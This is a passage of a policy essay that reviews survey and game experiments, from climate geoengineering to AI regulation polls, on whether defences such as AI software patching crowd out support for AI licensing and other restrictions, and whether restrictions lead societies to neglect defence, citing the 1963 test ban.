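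This result may not show crowding out. Two of the four advertisements asked people to support work on the new technology, and ignoring that request is weak evidence of anyone's views on emissions. The other two asked for help with cutting emissions and warned readers not to be "distracted" by the technology. These may have been bad advertisements because they introduced something unfamiliar only to dismiss it. But when Merk and Wagner used nearly the same wording to ask for likes, liberals responded to these two about as often as to the plain appeal, and moderates responded more often to the one about solar geoengineering. Merk and Wagner admit that their experiment mostly tests how people behave on Facebook.

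Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, used a smaller sample but a better measure of what people were willing to do. They paid 2,284 Americans to read three short texts and answer questions about them. Everyone read about abortion and gene editing, and the remaining text was about solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants could not tell from this mix that the study was about climate change, so they had little reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants could then donate up to 30 pence of their earnings to charity and click on a link to a real petition.

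Reading about geoengineering rather than racism made no significant difference to donations, petition clicks or support for a carbon tax. Of those who read about geoengineering, 15.4 per cent gave to the climate charity and 15.3 per cent clicked on the climate petition, compared with 14.8 and 15.8 per cent of those who read about racism. Average support for a carbon tax was 3.71 and 3.80 respectively on a five-point scale.

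Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also calculated that their data could rule out a change of more than 0.21 points for the carbon tax and more than 5 percentage points for donations. The limit for donations is fairly weak. Only about 15 per cent of people donated, so the study could not rule out that a third of donors had stopped giving.

The result also depends on the comparison group. People who had read about geoengineering rated their intention to cut their own emissions at 3.25 out of 5, close to the racism group's 3.29 but lower than the 3.45 of people who had read about ordinary emissions cuts. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo used the racism group as their baseline, and neither climate group differed from it by the strict standard they had set in advance. Still, the pattern resembles that of the newsletter campaign, where geoengineering also did worse than a message about cutting emissions.

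A fix might therefore reduce support for a policy by drawing attention away from it, without convincing anyone that the policy is less necessary. If a newspaper has room for one article on AI and hacking this week, an article on patching could reduce support for a licensing bill by taking the place of an article on the bill. However, the two comparisons are weak evidence because they were not designed to test this idea, and a later survey does not support it.

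In April 2024, researchers showed 2,509 US residents a message about the need to cut emissions, a message about solar geoengineering, both or neither, then asked about eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards. No message significantly changed average support, so the emissions message produced no clear gain that the geoengineering message could undo. People who saw both messages supported the policies more than people who saw neither, by 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary), but the p-value was 0.099, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.01 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.12, so a balanced pair of messages probably crowds out very little support, if any.

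Most participants who saw the geoengineering message took it in. About 70 per cent of them later recognised that some experts consider the technology promising, compared with about 20 per cent of the others. The message also made them more inclined to agree that without emissions cuts now, people would have to use unproven technologies with harmful consequences (by 0.195 standard deviations), and less inclined to believe that technology could solve the problem without cuts (by 0.144). Yet their support for climate policies barely changed.

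### Games in which the fix can backfire

Survey respondents don't have to worry about what other people will do with the fix. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) put 120 students into groups of three that faced a shared loss. In each round, students decided how much of their 100 units of money to spend on reducing the group's loss. This spending represented cutting emissions. From the sixth round, some groups also had a free technology they could use afterwards if they hadn't spent enough.

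Students with the technology spent more on prevention, an average of 41.0 units compared with 32.6 for students without it. In the first five rounds, before anyone had the technology, the two sets of groups spent almost exactly the same amount.

The reason is probably how the technology worked. Too much of it was harmful, the players disagreed about how much was right, and the whole group got the highest level that any member chose. Groups ended up with about 25 per cent more of it than was best for them. A player who spent more on prevention could give an overeager member less reason to use the technology.

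*Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) reports a follow-up experiment that varied the risk of the technology failing. The 104 participants played in groups of four, and each group started with 200 tokens. Each token a member gave up protected 1 per cent of everyone's remaining tokens, so giving up 100 protected them all. If a group fell short, any member could use a free technology that would either save all the remaining tokens or destroy them. Using it left the group better off on average only if its chance of success was higher than the share of tokens already protected.

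| Chance that the technology works | Tokens given up per group | Groups fully protected | Members who chose to use the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 77.9 | 8% | – |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36% | 15% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 39% | 7% |

Groups gave up more tokens when the technology had at least a 50 per cent chance of failing than when it didn't exist, and fewer when it was 90 per cent reliable. The decrease was not statistically significant, but with only 36 group results, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The standard theory predicts that groups with technology this reliable would give up nothing, and no group average came near zero.

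A software patch has little in common with the riskier versions of this technology. One hospital's patches don't destroy another hospital's records, and nobody supports a licensing law to stop others from patching too eagerly. The 90 per cent version is the closest match to a patch, and the only one that showed any hint of crowding out support for policy.

Legislators may still worry about public complacency when deciding whether to fund a defence. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate game by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) in which some participants played citizens and others played policymakers. The citizens showed no moral hazard, but the policymakers tended to expect it. A legislator who made the same mistake might withhold money for hospital security, or play down its success, to prevent complacency that would not have occurred.

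### Fixes that sound sufficient

Many of the experiments that have found crowding out involved a fix that sounded as if it might be enough. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, gave Americans different descriptions of geoengineering. People who were told it was a major solution worried less about climate change and were less supportive of cutting emissions. Describing it as a small part of the answer was less likely to have this effect.

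Raimi and colleagues also tested a description of geoengineering as disastrous. It made people see geoengineering as riskier but lowered their support for emissions cuts. In the games, by contrast, a frightening fix made people keener to avoid needing it. Fear of the fix therefore doesn't reliably increase support for the stricter policy. Perhaps people who read the disastrous description decided that the problem was hopeless, or stopped trusting those who proposed solutions.

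Carbon removal is a useful comparison because it doesn't sound frightening. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found that learning about it may reduce support for emissions cuts by making climate change seem less of a threat. But Hart and colleagues (2022), a team that included Campbell-Arvai, added a group that read about climate change without carbon removal, and found no effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo consider this sort of control essential because a text about carbon removal is also about climate change, and a comparison with people who read about neither can't separate the effects of the two topics.

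Just reminding people of small steps they have already taken can weaken their support for policy. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*, Werfel (2017) asked some Japanese survey respondents to tick off the energy-saving steps they had recently taken. They were then less willing to support a higher tax on carbon emissions than respondents who had not gone through the list.

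Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, tested a nudge that costs almost nothing and enrolls households in green electricity unless they opt out. People who could choose this nudge were less likely to support a carbon tax, and one of the six experiments found the same among people involved in policymaking. Hagmann and colleagues attribute the effect to false hope that the problem might be solved at little cost. When participants were told how little the nudge would achieve, the effect disappeared, and they still supported the nudge.

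That last result suggests that officials can defend hospitals and still keep the public interested in an AI licence. They could publicise a patching drive along with the number of flaws still open. Drivers relied too much on adaptive cruise control even though they knew its limits, but they had built up that habit on the road, and a voter reading about a patching drive has no such habit.

### Voluntary action by companies

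Companies sometimes announce a voluntary programme in the hope of avoiding a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether this works on the people whose demands lead to environmental laws. They surveyed members of the public, people affiliated with Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, and government officials. Respondents read about a hypothetical, modest programme by companies to do less environmental harm, with the number of companies in the industry that had joined varying between versions. They then said how much they supported much stricter government rules.

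Modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

This worked even on activists, who might be expected to be the hardest to satisfy, perhaps because they had plenty of support to withdraw. Similarly, a patching drive could weaken support for AI licensing among some of the people a licensing campaign depends on.

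It is hard to judge whether the respondents reduced their support too much. Suppose a strict law would cut an industry's pollution by 40 per cent, and a voluntary programme cuts it by 10 per cent if every company joins. The law would then add 30 percentage points to the programme's cut, a quarter less than it would achieve alone, so some loss of support would be rational offsetting. If half the companies joined, the programme would cut pollution by 5 per cent and the law would add 35 points. The support of someone who considered only pollution would therefore fall about twice as much with full participation as with half, so a stronger response to full participation is not in itself a mistake.

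Respondents may also have cared about the companies that stayed out. Unlike a promise, a law also binds companies that won't promise anything, but this advantage disappears once every company has joined. Fairness could matter too, because a law stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones. But respondents may have overlooked how little each company was doing, even when all of them took part.

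Other researchers have not always found this effect. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 Swiss voters about real industries, using either supermarkets' plastic waste or car importers' emissions. One group read about the companies' voluntary measures. Another read the same text, followed by an article accusing the companies of exaggerating. A third read an unrelated text about parliamentary procedure.

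The text about voluntary action had no significant effect on average support for new laws. It also didn't convince people that the companies' measures worked, so they had little reason to see new laws as less necessary. The supermarkets' main promise was to save 12,000 tonnes of plastic packaging, less than 5 per cent of the plastic waste from Swiss households. The test could also have missed a moderate effect. For plastic waste, support for strict regulation fell by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.25 points either way.

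The accusation of greenwashing was far more persuasive. It lowered the companies' rating for effectiveness by 0.68 points compared with the group that read about procedure, but support for strict regulation didn't change significantly. For AI, this suggests that exposing a weak defence may not win back support for a restriction. If a newspaper showed that most of the flaws targeted by a patching drive were still unpatched, it could convince readers that the drive had failed without making them support a licensing requirement.

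The Swiss averages combine opposite shifts in support that partly cancel out. Left-wing respondents and those who cared most about the environment became somewhat less supportive of regulation after reading about voluntary action. Among right-wing respondents and those who cared less about the environment, support rose slightly if it changed at all, and the accusation of greenwashing raised it further. Kolcava did not assign people's politics at random, so the differences could reflect something else about the groups.

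Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that company announcements can even raise support for legislation, depending on the listener's politics. Their two studies tested a different kind of fix, because the laws would have required what the companies were already doing. The American Bar Foundation's description of the project, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, gives the example of McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens, which might affect its customers' support for a ban on cages.

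A company that adopts a rule before the law requires it shows that the rule is workable, which makes it harder for competitors to say otherwise. If a leading AI developer submitted its models for outside testing, its example might help a bill that required every developer to do the same. A patching drive doesn't show that a licensing requirement is workable, and it gives legislators something else to support instead.

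### Why the results differ

Balanced descriptions of geoengineering have had little effect on support for climate policy. In surveys by Malhotra and colleagues, however, modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less supportive of strict rules. The difference has several possible explanations.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers asked their questions. Malhotra and colleagues repeatedly asked respondents about hypothetical situations. A person who sees that only the number of participating companies has changed may feel that their answer should change too. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo hid the purpose of their study, and Kolcava asked separate groups about real companies. If the method explains the difference, an experiment on AI that asked people about a series of imaginary patching drives would show a clear effect, but one that gave each person a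 single realistic news article would show almost none. The smaller estimate would better predict how voters react, because they learn about patching drives from the news.

Another possible explanation is that people respond to how many companies take part. A patching drive by one developer would then reduce support for a licensing bill less than a joint drive by all the leading developers. The White House accord of September 2026 would weaken support for stricter rules more than any single company's promises, even if the accord's terms were modest. An open-weight model from a developer outside the accord would strengthen support by reminding people that not every developer had joined. This explanation doesn't account for the nudge experiments, which didn't involve companies, but it fits the stronger effect of industry-wide programmes better than any other.

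The fixes also differ in how frightening they are. Spraying sulphuric acid into the upper atmosphere sounds alarming, and people who learn that scientists are considering it may conclude that climate change is worse than they thought. Merk and Wagner mention an earlier experiment with about 650 people in which information about solar geoengineering increased efforts to offset emissions, possibly out of fear. That experiment's main analysis adjusted for answers people gave after reading the text, which can bias the result. The second game by Cherry and colleagues is cleaner evidence because only the risk of the technology changed, though the fall in support after Raimi's "disastrous" description suggests the opposite.

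If this account is right, ordinary patches should weaken support for restrictions more than geoengineering weakens support for emissions cuts, because patches don't frighten people. The effect of Mythos is harder to predict, because the news that it had found serious flaws in widely used software also told readers that such a model existed, which might have made them more worried. An automated defence that could shut down parts of the power grid to stop an attack would be even more frightening, and might lead people to want tighter rules on both the attackers' models and the defenders'.

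People's beliefs about what the fix will achieve explain more of the results than fear does. Geoengineering reduced support for emissions cuts when it sounded like a major solution, the Japanese respondents became less supportive of policy after listing their own progress, and the nudge stopped affecting support for the carbon tax once people knew how small its impact was. Even the game with the reliable technology fits this explanation. The accusation of greenwashing fits less well, because it persuaded people that the voluntary measures were ineffective but barely changed their policy preferences. It may be easier to prevent a loss of support than to reverse it.

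If this is right, announcing that a patching drive has "secured" the country's hospitals would reduce support for a licensing bill more than describing the same drive as a first step. The size of the real improvement would matter less than how it was described. This would likely lead to excessive compensation, because a company that wants to avoid a licence has a strong incentive to describe its patches as generously as it can, and the security staff who could correct the description rarely write the press release.

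People's opinions about climate policy may also be harder to change than their opinions about AI. Most Americans have heard about carbon emissions for decades and know what their party thinks. Someone who has just heard of AI licensing has less of this background, so a single article could influence them more. Polls can measure how many people have an opinion on AI rules, but not how easily news of a defence would change it. If this explanation is right, the effects for AI should be larger now than in a few years, when the parties have settled on their positions.

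A fairly simple experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could show people an article about an AI patching drive, varying whether one company or all of them took part, and whether the article called the problem solved or reported how many flaws were still open. A control group would read about AI and hacking with no mention of patches, to separate the effect of the defence from that of the subject. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support for a licence from 50 to 40 per cent, and about 10,000 in each to detect a fall of two percentage points, which could still decide a close referendum.

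Even a perfect experiment on voters would miss much of the politics. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, note that research on voluntary corporate efforts has concentrated on public opinion because of its influence. But Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion matters "a lot less than what vested interests want". An AI company could cite a patching drive in a private meeting to argue against a licence, and the argument might succeed even if voters were as worried as before. The closest evidence on how officials would respond comes from a survey by Malhotra and colleagues. The officials surveyed supported strict rules less than the public did to begin with, and a modest promise from the whole industry lowered their support by about a quarter.

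## Public opinion on AI safeguards and restrictions

Pollsters have often asked Americans about rules for AI but rarely about defences against it. The closest they have come to directly testing whether safeguards reduce support for restrictions is a June 2026 poll, in which support for banning local data centres was much lower when the alternative included safety standards.

### A ban with two different alternatives

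The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. It calls its research independent, but it favours regulation, and its report on the poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), uses the results to argue for binding rules.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions. Each question paired a ban, under which new data centres "would not be allowed to be built in your community", with one of two alternatives. One let companies build them with no AI-specific regulation. The other let companies build them but put guardrails on the AI systems. These guardrails could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks and help for workers.

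| Choice offered | Ban | Allow with guardrails | Allow with no AI rules | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no AI rules | 57% | – | 21% | 22% |
| Ban or guardrails | 38% | 47% | – | 15% |
| Guardrails or no AI rules | – | 73% | 6% | 20% |

The press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, describes the fall from 57 to 38 per cent as voters changing their response to "the very same facility". But nobody needs to have changed their mind about anything. Suppose that 100 voters have fixed opinions:

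- 38 like the ban best, then guardrails, then no rules.
- 19 like guardrails best, then the ban, then no rules.
- 15 like guardrails best, then no rules, then the ban.
- 6 like no rules best, then guardrails, then the ban.
- 22 can't choose between the ban and no rules, though 7 of them would take guardrails over the ban.

These voters would give the ban 57 votes when the alternative is no rules and 38 when it is guardrails, as in the poll. The 19-point difference comes from people whose second choice was always the ban. Crowding out would mean that the existence of safeguards made people think less of the ban. To test for that, the institute would have had to tell only some respondents about safeguards and then ask everyone the same question about the ban. Instead, the same people apparently answered all three questions.

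The guardrails are also a restriction rather than a form of hardening, because they bind the companies that build AI. The poll therefore compares a strict rule with a milder one. Many people who oppose a nearby data centre may also be thinking of their electricity bills, which AI guardrails would not lower.

The poll's questions about a temporary ban on building more powerful AI produced a larger swing. Sixty-three per cent preferred the ban to no regulation, but only 21 per cent preferred it to guardrails. Yet 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is not very different from the ban. Support for a restriction evidently depends a great deal on the alternatives offered.

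That gives power to whoever chooses the options. A company facing a popular ban could back a milder law and win over many of the ban's supporters without making anyone feel safer. This would probably be harder with a voluntary measure, since voters preferred required safety reviews of advanced models to voluntary ones by 65 to 22 per cent, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. A patching drive might be an exception because it protects hospitals directly, but the institute didn't ask whether voters would accept one in place of a law.

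### Safeguards for the AI's own welfare

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) varied what people knew about safeguards, although these safeguards were for the AI's benefit. In May 2024, they surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, which includes the ability to feel pleasure and pain.

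Some respondents read that the company had safeguards to make the AI less likely to have painful experiences. Others read that it had none, and a control group read nothing about safeguards. Respondents then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

| Average support for the project | No safeguards | Safeguards not mentioned | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
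| Public | −0.70 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI researchers | −0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Among the public, 48 per cent supported the project when told it had safeguards, 21 per cent when told it had none, and 42 per cent when safeguards weren't mentioned. Most of the gap between the first two figures therefore comes from people's dislike of a project without safeguards. Across the two samples combined, telling respondents that the project had safeguards made no significant difference to support compared with not mentioning them. Perhaps people assume that a company will have some safeguards unless they hear otherwise.

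If the same is true of hacking, a report that hospitals have no protection would change more people's minds than a report that they have some. But it might not persuade them to support a law, just as the accusation of greenwashing in Kolcava's Swiss survey didn't.

The experiment is weak evidence about restrictions for two reasons. Respondents judged whether an AI might suffer, not whether it might hurt anyone. They also rated a company's project, and someone who likes a project better with safeguards may still want the government to regulate it. Elsewhere in the survey, 85 per cent of the public agreed that developers should introduce safeguards now, and 66 per cent agreed that governments should pass regulation now. Each person saw only half of the statements, but if both figures hold for the whole public, at least 51 per cent agree with both.

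### Trust in the companies

People have little reason to worry less about AI because of a safeguard they don't trust. In June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 per cent thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent thought they were mainly to protect the public. Another 15 per cent thought they were designed equally for both purposes, and 33 per cent weren't sure. Eighty per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of a risky system.

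Distrust on this scale could protect support for a licence, because voters may discount a patching drive run by an AI company. But voters who distrust a company's proposals for regulation may still trust its patches, because outsiders can test them. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz also found that modest corporate programmes weakened support for strict rules among the environmental activists they surveyed, who are unlikely to have been especially trusting of companies.

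Many people also have no firm view. When Verasight asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge if a model was safe, 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

An older survey did find that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing AI down or banning its most advanced forms. The AIMS survey questioned 1,099 American adults in mid-2023, and Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed it in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. The link was stronger for slowing AI down, and it disappeared for bans once they accounted for how risky people thought AI was. They suggest that people who trust the companies expect them to adopt safeguards voluntarily. The survey took place nearly three years before Mythos, so it is weak evidence of what people think now.

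By December 2025, the link between trust in technology firms and support for AI restrictions was harder to find. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and found no significant relationship between trust in these firms and support for regulating AI. However, they asked a much broader question, whether AI "requires regulation", and someone who trusts the companies can agree with that while opposing a ban.

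Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They preferred governments to firms by only about 3 points.

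The AI Policy Institute found a 38-point gap on a similar subject. Nationality explains some of the difference between this and Lundgren and Tallberg's result, since Brazilians in their survey slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The question format probably matters too. People asked only who should set the standards have nothing else to weigh, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had two other features to consider.

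None of the proposals included hardening, so the experiment can't show whether people would accept it in place of restrictions. People who considered AI riskier had a stronger preference for safety over innovation, so a defence that made AI seem less risky might weaken that preference. However, Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary how risky AI seemed, and people who worry about AI may also differ from others in ways that explain the preference.

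### Opinion before and after Project Glasswing

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same question about regulation before and after Project Glasswing began in April 2026. In February and March, 65 per cent of 1,330 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*). In June and July, 68 per cent of 1,320 adults thought so (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*).

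The centre treats this as no change. Its margins of error imply that the true change was probably between a fall of 2 points and a rise of 8, so a large fall is unlikely, but the two surveys could easily have missed a small one. They did detect a large shift on another question, as opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent.

Support for regulation had risen somewhat by the autumn. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 per cent wanted more regulation in October, up 6 points from December 2025. The share who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7 to 21 per cent over the same period. A University of Southern California survey, reported in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), also found that 76 per cent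 said in October that the government was doing too little. The survey used a different panel from Annenberg's, so the two results don't establish a trend.

Support for AI restrictions did not visibly fall after Project Glasswing, the year's best-known defensive effort, but this is poor evidence that defences don't reduce support. Most people had probably never heard of the project. Those who had would also have heard about Mythos, and their alarm about it could have offset any reassurance.

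The wording of the Annenberg question is a further problem, because "too little" depends on what the government has already done. Someone who wanted no more regulation than the screening in June's executive order should have stopped answering "too little" after the order, without changing their views. The figure could therefore stay steady even if people came to want more regulation.

Even if everyone had followed the news, there is also reason to expect only a small fall in support for regulation, because patching software gives people no reason to worry less about their jobs. When Navigator Research asked people to pick their two greatest concerns about AI, 44 per cent chose safety and security, which covered cyberattacks and scams as well as dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. Another 35 per cent chose the economy, and the same share chose effects on society, such as fake content.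 If support for regulation fell sharply after a patching drive, much of the fall would probably be excessive compensation.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on whether AI defences weaken support for restrictions, or the reverse, would need five groups, each reading something different.

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | An article that doesn't mention AI |
| Threat | An article about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals |
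| Accurate defence | The threat article, plus a patching drive, with the number of flaws fixed and still open |
| Exaggerated defence | The threat article, plus a company's statement that the same drive has "secured" hospitals |
| Restriction | The threat article, plus news that a licensing law has taken effect |

Comparing the accurate-defence group with the threat group would show how people respond to a defence when they know its limits. Any further loss of support in the exaggerated-defence group would come from the exaggeration, so it would be a fair estimate of excessive compensation. The restriction group would test the opposite concern, whether people stop wanting to pay for hospital security once a law is in place.

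The unrelated article provides a baseline for measuring alarm. Suppose that reading about attacks raises support for a licence by 5 points and reading about the patches lowers it by 3. An ordinary poll before and after the news would find a rise of 2 points, and the pollster might conclude that the patches had no effect on public opinion.

The main outcome should be support for one specific bill, such as one requiring a licence for advanced models, with no alternative offered. A separate question should ask about public money for hospital security, so that people can support both. Since stating an opinion takes little effort, researchers could also offer a link for writing to a senator and record who uses it. They should repeat the main questions a month later, because an effect that lasts only a few minutes has little political importance.

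Two other questions would help separate sensible reactions from mistaken ones. Researchers could ask people to estimate what share of attacks hospitals now stop, which would show whether they overrate the patches. They could also ask separately how worried people are about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, since patches are a reason to worry less only about hacking.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support from 50 to 47 per cent, researchers would need about 4,350 people in each group, or nearly 22,000 in all. If they found no difference, they could still rule out a fall of more than about 2 points. A poll the size of the AI Policy Institute's, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect only a shift of about 9 points or more.

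Asking the same people about the bill a few weeks beforehand would make the experiment cheaper. If their earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7, about 2,200 people per group would be enough. Finding a 3-point difference between Democrats' and Republicans' reactions would take about four times as many people as finding a 3-point effect overall, even with the parties equally represented.

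Legislators matter more than voters here, but there are too few of them for an experiment this precise. The United States has roughly 7,400 state legislators. If a tenth of them took part and researchers used only the threat and accurate-defence articles, each group would have about 370 people, and the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 10 points or more.

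## Whether restrictions make societies neglect defence

The argument that limits on AI lead people to neglect defence starts with how those limits might fail. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that keeping dangerous AI away from criminals depends on a single chokepoint, the companies that build the models. Investment in resilience spreads protection across hospitals, power companies, laboratories and software firms. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, the chokepoint stops working, and the damage will be greater if hospitals and power companies haven't prepared.

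They think the chokepoint tempts governments anyway, because it is easier to act on. A president can restrict AI companies without Congress, for instance by using emergency powers over industry under the Defense Production Act. Building resilience requires Congress to pass laws and find money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to keep thousands of local organisations informed about new threats. Restricting AI companies is also morally satisfying, because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk.

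Kapoor and Narayanan still accept some restrictions. They think testing models before release could give defenders more time, and they call export controls on chips a modest measure. They also concede that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They object to making restriction the main defence because they believe publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

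Toner reaches a similar conclusion. She points out that any given capability soon becomes cheap to reproduce, even though the best models cost more to train every year. A government that wants to stop novices from hacking the power grid has to restrict a fixed level of capability, which more and more people can afford. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land falls under suspicion.

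Suppose that training a model able to hack a power grid costs $300 million today, and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year, to $100 million next year, about $11 million in three years and $1.2 million in five. A government that can watch everyone who spends at least $10 million on training has about three years before the cost falls below that threshold. Lowering the threshold to $1 million adds only about two more years and requires the government to watch far more people.

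Toner therefore thinks restriction can only create an adaptation buffer. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open release and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon. By 2025 she thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun. She also sees a use for chip export controls, which can limit who builds the largest computing clusters, though they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

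She estimates a longer buffer than Kapoor and Narayanan do. She writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. The difference matters to defenders, because a few months might be enough to patch a popular web browser but not to overhaul the security of a power grid.

### How neglect could make a restriction harmful

A restriction that fails isn't necessarily worse than none. In a hypothetical example, without a restriction, AI-assisted attacks on hospitals would start now and do 100 units of harm in the first year. Hospitals learn from the attacks, so the harm falls by 30 per cent a year. A restriction prevents all the attacks for three years and then collapses.

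| Situation | Harm in the first year of attacks | Total harm over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 324 |
| Restriction, and hospitals do nothing | 100 | 306 |
| Restriction, and hospitals become a third more exposed | 133 | 407 |
| Restriction, and hospitals make two years' progress | 49 | 150 |

If hospitals merely waste the three years, the attacks arrive later and the ten-year total is slightly lower. The restriction does harm only if hospitals end up more exposed than they were at the start, though in this example a 6 per cent increase in exposure is enough.

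Hospitals could become more exposed for at least three reasons. One is false security. For example, a hospital's finance committee might buy a scanner instead of investing in defence because it thinks the US government has dealt with AI. This is the lulling effect in its usual sense, and accurate information should reduce it.

Restrictions can also lead to neglect of defence by competing with it for money and attention. A health department with ten officials working on AI may assign eight of them to a licensing scheme, leaving two to help hospitals, even though everyone in the department knows how exposed the hospitals are. A separate budget for defence would help, but better information wouldn't help much. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about easy executive action is mostly about this competition.

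Hospitals could also lose practice at defending themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the early internet became safer after worms did billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Software companies responded by rewarding people who reported flaws, automating tests and patching faster. A restriction that stops small attacks removes that practice, much as a levee stops the small floods that remind people of the risk. But those attacks hurt people, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government help with security might have reduced the damage. They recommend rehearsals, a less harmful way to learn, in which experts use AI to attack schools, hospitals and power grids to find the weak points.

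### The 1963 test ban

The longest-running argument about whether restrictions create a false sense of security is over nuclear arms control. Richard Perle, a prominent American critic of agreements with the Soviet Union, held that democracies "will not sacrifice to protect their security" unless they feel in danger, and that every sign of cooperation with the Soviets weakened that feeling. Arms Control Wonk's *The Lulling Effect of Arms Control* (2009) reproduces his statement. In 1987 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones contrasted this lulling effect with a stimulating effect, in which an agreement leads a country to put more effort into the weapons and defences that the agreement still allows.

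The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. At the Senate hearings, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the chiefs' most serious reservations came from fear of "a euphoria in the West" that would eventually make the country less vigilant. The chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government adopt four safeguards. President Kennedy promised them in a letter to Senate leaders on 10 September, and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) traces what became of the safeguards.

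| Safeguard promised in 1963 | Later history |
|---|---|
| Aggressive underground testing | Continued until 1992 |
| Modern laboratories able to attract and keep scientists | Still well funded in 2008, though officials complained of lost expertise |
| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly | President Ford reduced it to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress barred spending on it in 1993 |
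| Better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity | Continued, with shortages of instrument specialists and experienced analysts by the 2000s |

The United States kept testing nuclear weapons underground after the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Michael Krepon counts more than 700 underground tests that resulted from the safeguards (*Lulling and Stifling*, Arms Control Wonk, 2014). Gerber notes that underground testing increased after the treaty (*Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, 2023), and the National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making such tests routine.

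This is evidence against a strong lulling effect, but the promise may have prevented the neglect the chiefs feared. It's also possible that they were wrong about euphoria and the tests would have gone ahead without any promise. France and China stayed outside the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere, but they were building their first arsenals, so their testing doesn't show what the United States would have done without the treaty.

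The safeguard on atmospheric tests decayed over its first 13 years and was gone after 30. Complacency may have contributed, but most of the decay was probably rational offsetting. Underground tests had turned out to be more useful than expected, staying ready to resume atmospheric tests was expensive, and resuming them would have been unpopular. By 1993 the Soviet Union had also ceased to exist.

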